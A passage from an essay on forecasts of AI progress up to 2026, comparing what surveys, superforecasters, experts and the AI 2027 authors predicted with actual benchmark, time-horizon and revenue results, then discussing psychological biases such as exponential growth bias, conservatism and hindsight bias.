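Her January forecast may have been too low, but METR's measurements can't show whether it was. The spring estimate of about sixteen hours for Mythos is near the bottom of her original range, and METR considered any higher estimate unreliable on the tasks it was then using. A revised opinion, even from someone who works at METR, is weaker evidence than a measured result, but it does show that a specialist who had deliberately forecast above the trend thought within weeks that she should have forecast much higher.

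### Forecasters who expected too much

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to forecast the coming year. The 421 respondents were unlike the LEAP panel. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

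These people forecast five benchmarks, and their medians were good.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real bugs in Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
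| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Cybench was the only benchmark on which the group's forecast was far too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to ordinary programming, the group expected too much. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 71.7%. The median respondent expected a rise of about 16 percentage points from there, but the actual rise was about nine, so the error was large relative to the gain they were forecasting. Epoch found this slightly puzzling, since at least one of the models it had tested could solve 87% of the problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% in June 2026, so the forecast score was reached at most about six months late.

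The RE-Bench result also warrants some caution. It comes from a single model on five of the seven problems, and other models released at about the same time might have done better. Some respondents had also forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average the benchmark allows.

People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts than the rest. Those who expected them later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Cotra finished third out of the 421.

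*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project published this scenario, in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number in the scenario with the real one and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, a development that the scenario places one year after publication would take about a year and a half. In July 2026 they added that newer data put the pace nearer 75%.

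Scores on SWE-bench Verified again fell short of the forecast. The scenario had a model scoring 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario also had companies reaching certain valuations too early, by about four months in OpenAI's case.

The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast one uses. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was at 66% of the pace on the graph the authors had published, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace on the typical path of the model they had meant to show. The overall percentage also depends on how they averaged. Across all the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred to average within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%.

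Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published each prediction and its result in a spreadsheet for others to check. AI 2027 described the course of events that its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Events running behind the scenario therefore don't prove that either of them overestimates AI.

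### Examinations and mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics have been too low more consistently than forecasts about code. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to run contests on the best benchmark scores AI would reach in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports the results for June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected a top score of 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was slightly slower than they expected on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference.

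Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with other people's in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). This time he and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did well. The Hypermind contestants, who had made their forecasts in 2021, were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had an extra year of results to learn from, which explains part of the difference.

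The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a fairer comparison between kinds of forecaster, because they answered the same questions over the same months. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them were about AI achievements:

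| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes a probability below 50%, and the superforecasters were further off each time. But the four questions aren't independent, so the results are closer to one or two large surprises than to four.

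The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasts for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines that year were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual amount was about 0.01 million. So the participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither beat a simple forecast of no change.

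The accuracy of forecasts about FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, varied greatly between forecasters. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 with several more months of evidence than they had, forecast that AI would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he reports that AI had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

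The largest errors concerned unsolved problems. In 2023 AI researchers gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the even-odds date was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. That would make the later survey's date about 28 years too late. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

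Todd himself had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who expected such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

The researchers' answers were also hard to reconcile. In 2024 they expected machines to do every human task better than people by 2042, but they didn't expect a machine to solve a famous problem in mathematics until 2054. This suggests that many respondents didn't check one answer against another, although both forecasts could be right if human mathematicians also fail to solve such a problem by 2042.

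### Revenue, jobs and public opinion

AI Digest's respondents forecast revenue less accurately than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI points out that even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

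AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would be $18 billion at the end of 2025, and it was about $20 billion. For September 2026, it predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company, but Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had already passed $100 billion in July. Todd may be an exception, since he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year and now suspects that this is too high.

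AI sales have grown fast, but Todd notes that AI has still had no large effect on economic output or employment. He wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. Forecasters somewhat underestimated AI use at work. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

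Public opinion moved less than AI Digest's respondents had expected. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Their forecasts about OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks had mixed results. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for the models' ability to act autonomously, and only a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened.

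### Was almost everyone too slow?

In October 2026 Todd argued that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. He thought superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. In his view, the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

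The main results by group are as follows. "Faster" means that AI progressed faster than the group had forecast.

| Group | Forecast | Outcome | AI was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | simple Python code by 2026 | 2021 to early 2023 | faster |
| AI researchers, 2016 | about 9 of 32 milestones by early 2023 | 10 | about as forecast |
| AI researchers, 2024 | a famous open mathematics problem by about 2054 | apparently solved in September 2026 | much faster |
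| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | 24.6% on average for four AI results | all four happened | faster |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 9.7% on average for the same results | all four happened | much faster |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | at least 33%, almost at once | much faster |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | probably faster |
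| The public, spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | faster |
| AI Digest respondents | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | slower |
| AI Digest respondents | revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | much faster |
| Authors of AI 2027 | the pace of their scenario | 65%, later about 75% | slower |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 16 hours in spring, then beyond METR's old tasks | not settled |

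Todd's claim is right about the broad panels. The median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all underestimated progress on hard benchmarks, time horizons and mathematics. The misses were also large compared with the time available. Bad luck with the date can't explain a forecast for the end of 2030 that fails around the end of 2025.

His ranking of the groups is less certain. The 2022 tournament supports it, and so does the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that when experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually predict more progress. But by spring 2026, the superforecasters' median for the 80% horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner.

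"Almost everyone" also leaves out the people who were paying the most attention. AI Digest's respondents were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high on the best-known coding benchmark. AI 2027 predicted too much progress on most of the numbers its team graded. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. That is a fair judgement of its accuracy, but AI 2027 still overestimated progress, which is the opposite of the error in Todd's title.

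His own record is also milder than the title suggests. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the two that missed were both much too low. Many of the other forecasts in the table have deadlines that haven't arrived, so they can't have turned out too high yet. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, which is that since early 2025, most people outside a small circle of AI watchers have expected too little from AI on difficult technical tasks, and nearly everyone, including that circle, has expected too little revenue. The cautious forecasts have been right so far about the effects that most people would notice, such as jobs and economic growth.

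## Why do people expect too little progress?

Psychologists had several explanations for this kind of error long before people began forecasting AI benchmark scores. They tested these explanations on savings, epidemics and bags of coloured chips, so applying them to AI requires a further inference. Some forecasters have also written down why they chose their numbers. This is direct evidence about AI forecasts, but it comes from only a few people, and some of them wrote after learning that they had been wrong, so hindsight bias may have affected their explanations.

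### Compound growth

Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. After seven months it is two hours. Someone who expects it to keep growing by one hour every seven months will predict 11 hours after ten such periods, or just under six years, while doubling gives 1,024 hours.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's 2018 doctoral dissertation on how people judge AI, traces the research back to 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria had people forecast pollution. In 2009 Stango and Zinman described the bias as persistent and substantial. Meikle asked 455 Americans to guess, without a calculator, what one dollar would grow to at various interest rates. At 50% a year for 40 years, the answer is about $11 million. Everyone who got that question guessed too low, and Meikle's figures imply a median guess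 of about $135. At 10% a year, 79% guessed too low.

People make the same mistake about real events. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, much as if they had drawn a straight line through a curve. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

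The idea that people replace a curve with a straight line fits the AI record less well than its popularity suggests. When the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, they allowed for a doubling about every seven months, so they accounted for compounding. Their forecast looks too low because growth sped up. The experts expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the public expected this by 2037. A straight line through each group's own forecast for 2026 reaches eight hours before 2030, so people thinking linearly would have given earlier dates. Both groups must have expected a slowdown or had some other reason for caution.

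How the data is plotted also affects the bias. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity, steady doubling looks like a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people's predictions for an epidemic were close to correct on such charts and fell furthest short on ordinary ones, especially late in the epidemic. People who follow time horizons on a logarithmic chart should therefore be less prone to the bias.

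The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, who argued that time horizons were following an S-curve and would soon level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend on the same day. Those releases alone couldn't show where the curve would bend, but METR's estimates have kept rising since. The researchers were wrong about the near future, but they had considered exponential growth and rejected it rather than failed to imagine it.

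Meikle also tested the idea directly on AI. He predicted that ordinary people would expect human-level AI later than specialists did, but his participants expected it sooner. Their median date was 2040, while specialists surveyed several years earlier had said 2045. For a computer that could pass an hour-long Turing test, the participants said 2030 and the specialists said 2040.

### Small gains on hard benchmarks

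Todd gives a more specific reason for his own low forecasts in early 2025. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Suppose that a model's ability improves steadily and that a benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. At first the model can solve only the few easiest problems, and the score barely moves. Later it reaches the many problems of middling difficulty and the score climbs quickly, until only a few very hard ones remain. The score follows an S-shaped curve. To recover the steady improvement underneath, one can convert each score *p*, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

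ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In the simplest model of this kind, the log-odds rise by the same amount in every period. Todd's three examples then look like this:

| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |

If a score starts at 2% and gains 0.71 in log-odds every six months, it rises to 4%, 8%, 15%, 26%, 42% and then 60% after three years. A forecaster who saw the first step and expected two more percentage points every six months would predict 14% after three years.

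The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have made the same mistake when forecasting scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The best score was about 7% when they answered, and their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. These forecasts rise by about seven percentage points in the first year and about five a year afterwards, which is nearly a straight line. In log-odds, they rise by 0.82 in the first year and only 0.28 a year afterwards. Either the experts expected progress to slow to a third of its first-year pace, or they were thinking in percentage points, and we can't tell which from the medians.

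Scores at the bottom of the scale are the most misleading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a benchmark on which the best-known models rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect that meaningful progress would take years more. But a model scores zero whether it is close to solving its first problem or nowhere near. The log-odds of a zero score are minus infinity, so nobody can calculate how far the models had come before they scored anything.

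Todd reports that he had corrected this mistake and another about trends by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He is judging his own work, and because he made both corrections at once, it is hard to attribute the improvement to either one. Still, few of the proposed causes have even this much support from someone who was forecasting AI at the time.

### Slow changes of mind

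In a classic psychology experiment, participants know that one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participants estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

Each red chip multiplies the odds on the red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, and the odds are

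(7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

This is a probability of 0.97. Most people answer about 0.7, which would be correct after a single red chip.

The psychologist Ward Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. He thought they understood what each chip meant but were bad at combining the evidence from several chips. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had found that people came closer to changing their minds as much as they should when each chip carried less information.

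Experiments with much weaker evidence show that people can also react too strongly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people a similar task with 16 strengths of evidence. If *S* is the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's log-odds, their participants behaved on average as if it were

0.88 × *S*^0.76

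For someone who starts at 50%, evidence that should raise the probability to 90% raises it to only about 83%, while evidence that should raise it to 51% raises it to about 52%, twice the proper change. People overreact to evidence that should raise the probability to less than about 64% and underreact to stronger evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on American shares, where prices moved too much long before the outcome and too little shortly before it.

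A new model that solves problems no earlier model could is strong evidence of progress, so these experiments suggest that people will react too little to it. But the right reaction is harder to calculate than it was with the chips. A fair test needs the same person's forecasts before and after the news, and an estimate of how much the news should have changed them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys which return to the same experts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's do, may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. Until someone has run such a test, the evidence for conservatism comes from laboratory experiments rather than from forecasts of AI progress.

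It also doesn't describe everyone. After Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, Cotra more than quadrupled her forecast for the year's best time horizon. According to Planned Obsolescence, her reasons included the model's results on METR's tasks and the fact that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would each take a person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect and the tasks were unusually well specified, but she thought the work was better than most people had expected.

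### Rules that work for other subjects

Expecting little change is usually sensible. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in its 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. It explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where cautious forecasts often do well. That caution could explain why they gave all four AI results in that tournament lower probabilities than the specialists did, although this is a guess from the pattern of their answers.

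Todd's account of his own caution is firmer evidence. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to the older one, so he often forecast a number about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and those forecasts were too low.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of five hours, and a forecaster thinks the horizon is equally likely to double every seven months or every four. After a year, the slower trend gives about 16 hours and the faster one gives 40. A forecast of 25 or 28 hours is a reasonable compromise, but it will be too low if the faster trend continues and too high if the slower one does. Since all forecasters face the same two possibilities, those who compromise this way will all be wrong in the same direction, even if none of them reasoned badly.

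Other cautious forecasters expected slower progress because they saw much of the gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a one-off. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts their argument. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement seemed to come from the extra time, and companies couldn't keep multiplying that time without many more chips.

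The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a different case in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra. He argues that agents will often have to learn unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. He also thinks agents do worse where mistakes are expensive, as in shopping on someone's behalf, and he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make them reliable. Both problems are smaller in software, because an agent can run a program, see it fail and try again with little harm done. His argument could therefore be right about much of the economy even though AI coding has advanced quickly. Evidence can test the argument, and calling it a bias would not answer it.

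Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recommends forecasting many subjects by extending trends, but warns that in AI this method ties forecasters to what systems can already do. It argues that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks at which current systems fail completely or almost completely, so there is no trend to extend for those tasks.

Cotra suggests that progress in AI coding might speed up because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Several people can hardly share an hour of debugging, but teams routinely split up a project that would take one person many months. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep going almost indefinitely by delegating pieces to one another. She doubts that this will fully work, since somebody has to keep the whole project in mind.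 A forecaster who only extrapolated from shorter tasks would miss the possibility.

### Out-of-date starting points

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster doesn't know where AI stands today. If time horizons double every seven months, a programmer who last tried a coding agent 14 months ago will think the horizon is a quarter of its true length. Even if the programmer predicts the growth rate correctly, every forecast will be too low by a factor of four.

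Meikle found that the public knew little about what AI had achieved. In September 2017 he asked 213 Americans when computers would do, or had already done, a series of tasks.

| Task | When Meikle says a computer did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
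| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

The same people were asked when computers would write programs that 100 random people would judge comparable to human ones. Their median answer was 2030, and 15% said never. Meikle thought computers might already have managed this in 2017, which seems generous, but today's coding agents very probably would. He attributes all these answers to exponential growth bias. Simple ignorance explains the four in the table at least as well, because knowing who won a poker tournament eight months earlier doesn't require imagining a growth curve.

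People who follow AI closely can also base forecasts on old figures. According to Epoch AI, some respondents to AI Digest's survey reasoned from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI's o3 had already scored almost 72%. The organisers updated the reference figures only several weeks after the survey opened. This is direct evidence that old figures lowered some forecasts about coding, but the effect was modest, since the group's median forecast was still too high.

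### Hard for people, easy for machines

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how difficult they are, while abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard. Someone who ranks tasks by how hard they feel will therefore expect AI to learn some of them in the wrong order.

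The surveys of AI researchers fit the paradox fairly well. Machines learned to fold laundry later than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected, while most of the tasks they learned earlier than expected involved language or code. Later respondents still put computing and mathematics among the last things machines would master. They may have assumed that mathematical research, which is extremely hard for people, would be just as hard for machines.

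Some forecasters gave reasons of this kind. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that AI Digest's respondents gave and found that several whose forecasts were too low on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, hadn't extended the existing trend. Instead, they said they expected the problems, which come from professional contests, to be quite hard. Todd gave AI low odds of solving a Millennium Prize problem soon, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing original ideas.

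Moravec's paradox doesn't reliably predict when AI will learn a particular task. A 2013 textbook on decision-making, which Meikle quotes, began by saying that recognising faces and catching a ball were far beyond the most powerful computers. Two years later, a computer beat people in an image-recognition contest. How quickly AI learns a task seems to depend more on how many examples developers can collect and whether a computer can check the answers. There are plenty of examples of code, and a computer can often check code by running it.

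Laboratory experiments suggest that people judge machines by human standards. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made a series of decisions and predicted what AI models such as GPT-4o would choose. On average, they overestimated how similar the AI's choices would be to people's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing that the abilities don't. Someone with that expectation who sees a chatbot fail at a child's puzzle will conclude that it can't write a compiler.

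The same belief can lead people to overestimate AI, because they may assume that a machine that plays superb chess is good at everything else. Participants in the second study also tended to overestimate the AI relative to themselves. Neither experiment asked anyone to forecast AI progress, so the results better explain how people could misjudge which tasks AI will master first than why they expect too little progress overall.

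### Reputation and wishful thinking

Wrongly predicting rapid progress may make an expert look gullible, while wrongly predicting slow progress is a mistake many others make too. Todd says many people accused him of believing AI executives' hype when he argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. He now thinks the article underestimated progress. His experience shows that the accusation is common, but he published his view anyway.

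If experts were hiding their real expectations, their colleagues would tend to overestimate how sceptical the group was. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports this pattern in a survey. Participants estimated the chance that computer systems with subjective experience would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer in their own group. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but the true median was 50%. Philosophers and scientists from other fields were almost exactly right about their own group. However, the survey was about conscious machines, and one participant pointed out that people who take part in such a survey may be unusually open to the idea.

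Reputation is also a weak explanation for the survey results described earlier. The organisers usually publish medians, so nobody has to defend a personal answer in public. Reputation may matter more in interviews, articles and official reports.

Forecasters also misjudged AI companies' incentives. Many of AI Digest's respondents thought the companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this one of the two main reasons for the respondents' low forecasts. The evidence comes from the forecasters themselves, and it concerns what they expected companies to report more than what they thought AI could do.

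People may also reject rapid progress because they dislike where it leads. In one of Meikle's experiments, participants chose how much more intelligent people were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. He then showed them what their answers implied and asked how far they agreed. For example, someone who thought people were a thousand times more intelligent, and that computers improved by 50% a year, would learn that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than people in 50 years. Meikle and Bonner later published this line of research in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas' summary, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, reports that people reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves.

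That is direct evidence about attitudes to AI, but it can be read more charitably. "600,000 times more intelligent" has no clear meaning, and few things grow by 50% a year for half a century. A participant could sensibly decide that the growth rate was reasonably accurate for the present but a bad guide to the 2060s.

### Why didn't these biases prevent overestimates?

AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* overestimated it on most of the measures its authors graded. If people always underestimated exponential growth and always changed their minds too slowly, these forecasts should not have been too high.

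Several of the biases can make people expect too much progress as well as too little. *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that people underestimated future growth when shown an ordinary chart and overestimated it when shown a logarithmic one. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence, though in betting and options markets they found this mainly when the outcome was far off. A small item of AI news might similarly move someone's forecast date for human-level AI more than it should.

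The S-curve can also mislead people near the top of a benchmark. The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens from there, but some of AI Digest's respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified, already at about 72%, was on the steep part, where scores rise quickly. The median forecast of 88% required a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, while the actual score of 80.9% was a gain of 0.51. The respondents therefore expected about twice as much progress as occurred, although their median forecast was only seven percentage points too high.

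Other respondents forecast high scores partly because companies were putting effort into this benchmark and its tasks suited reasoning models well. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and can't fully explain why the score wasn't higher. Sound reasoning can lead to forecasts that are too high, as it did here, or too low, as with Todd's compromise between two trends.

How much forecasters know about the subject also matters. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored her December 2024 predictions for 2025. She had expected somewhat too much progress on benchmarks and far too little revenue. A general tendency to expect too little can't explain both errors. Epoch AI suggests that AI Digest's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, which would also explain Cotra's results.

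Even superforecasters may not be cautious about everything. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute described them as the most optimistic group about AI's ability to forecast. Their median forecast was that AI would beat them on a benchmark of forecasting questions in 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that summary, arguing that it differs greatly from the institute's full report. If the summary is right, superforecasters expected fast progress in the skill they know best, whereas AI researchers tended to expect their own field to be among the last that machines would master.

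Forecasts of human-level AI have a longer history of being too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a habit of placing it roughly 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do all human work within 20 years fits this pattern. The paper leaves open whether the earlier dates in recent surveys come from the same habit or from real evidence. People can therefore be too optimistic about a distant, vaguely defined goal and still underestimate next year's score on a coding benchmark.

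In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI greatly overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. This is the strongest reason not to blame a single bias. If they had raised all their forecasts of technological progress to correct for exponential growth bias, they would have done better on AI but even worse on hydrogen.

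## Why do people revise their memories and standards once AI can do the task?

A forecaster who predicted that AI would take years longer to do a task than it did can admit the mistake and try to learn from it. It is more comfortable to misremember the forecast, find a reason why it wasn't really wrong, or decide that the task never mattered much. Psychologists have studied all three of these reactions, though mostly in people thinking about politics, wars or art rather than AI.

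### Remembering a better forecast

Shortly before Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, two psychologists in Israel, asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible results, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. They did the same for his visit to Moscow that May. Some time after each trip, they asked the students, without having warned them, to recall their estimates or reconstruct any they had forgotten. They then asked which of the events the students believed had happened.

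*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) compares the probabilities that 116 students gave to events with the probabilities they later remembered giving. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Memory was less distorted for events they believed had not happened. For those events, 57% tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given, close to the half that random errors would produce.

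For events that students believed had happened, the typical remembered probability, in per cent, was roughly

54 + 0.37 × (original probability)

A student who had said 30% would therefore remember about 65%. This line probably exaggerates the effect of hindsight. Many of the events that happened had looked likely beforehand, so a student who forgot a low answer and guessed sensibly would have guessed high even without hindsight. The count of students is less open to this objection, because guessing would also lead students to remember unusually high answers as lower.

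Because of these errors, the students forgot most of their surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But among the events they remembered rating below 30%, they believed hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth feared that people who forget their surprises won't learn from them. Someone who gave an event 30% and remembers 50% may resolve to prepare better for events at 50%, and the next event they rate at 30% will surprise them again. Similarly, a programmer who wrongly remembers giving AI a fair chance of fixing bugs by now has no reason to ask what was wrong with the forecast.

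Researchers have assumed this harm more often than they have shown it. In the doctoral dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) notes that psychologists had long speculated that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgements, but Silverstein knew of no earlier evidence that it does. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) says that the bias could, "in the extreme", lead to a future full of surprises.

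### "It had to happen"

Hindsight also affects people who never made a forecast. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes giving students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read one of four possible endings, which Fischhoff presented as true although three were false. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a probability of 34%. Those who were told the British had won gave it 57%, based on the same account. Across all the events and endings, being told an outcome raised its probability in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

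The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave their highest relevance rating to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it among the less relevant facts. When Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they couldn't fully ignore it.

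*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a research review, divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion is the mistaken belief that one predicted the event, inevitability is the belief that it had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one personally knew it would. A person can have one without another. For example, the programmer from the first section might correctly remember predicting 2030, yet now feel that AI was bound to learn to fix bugs years earlier.

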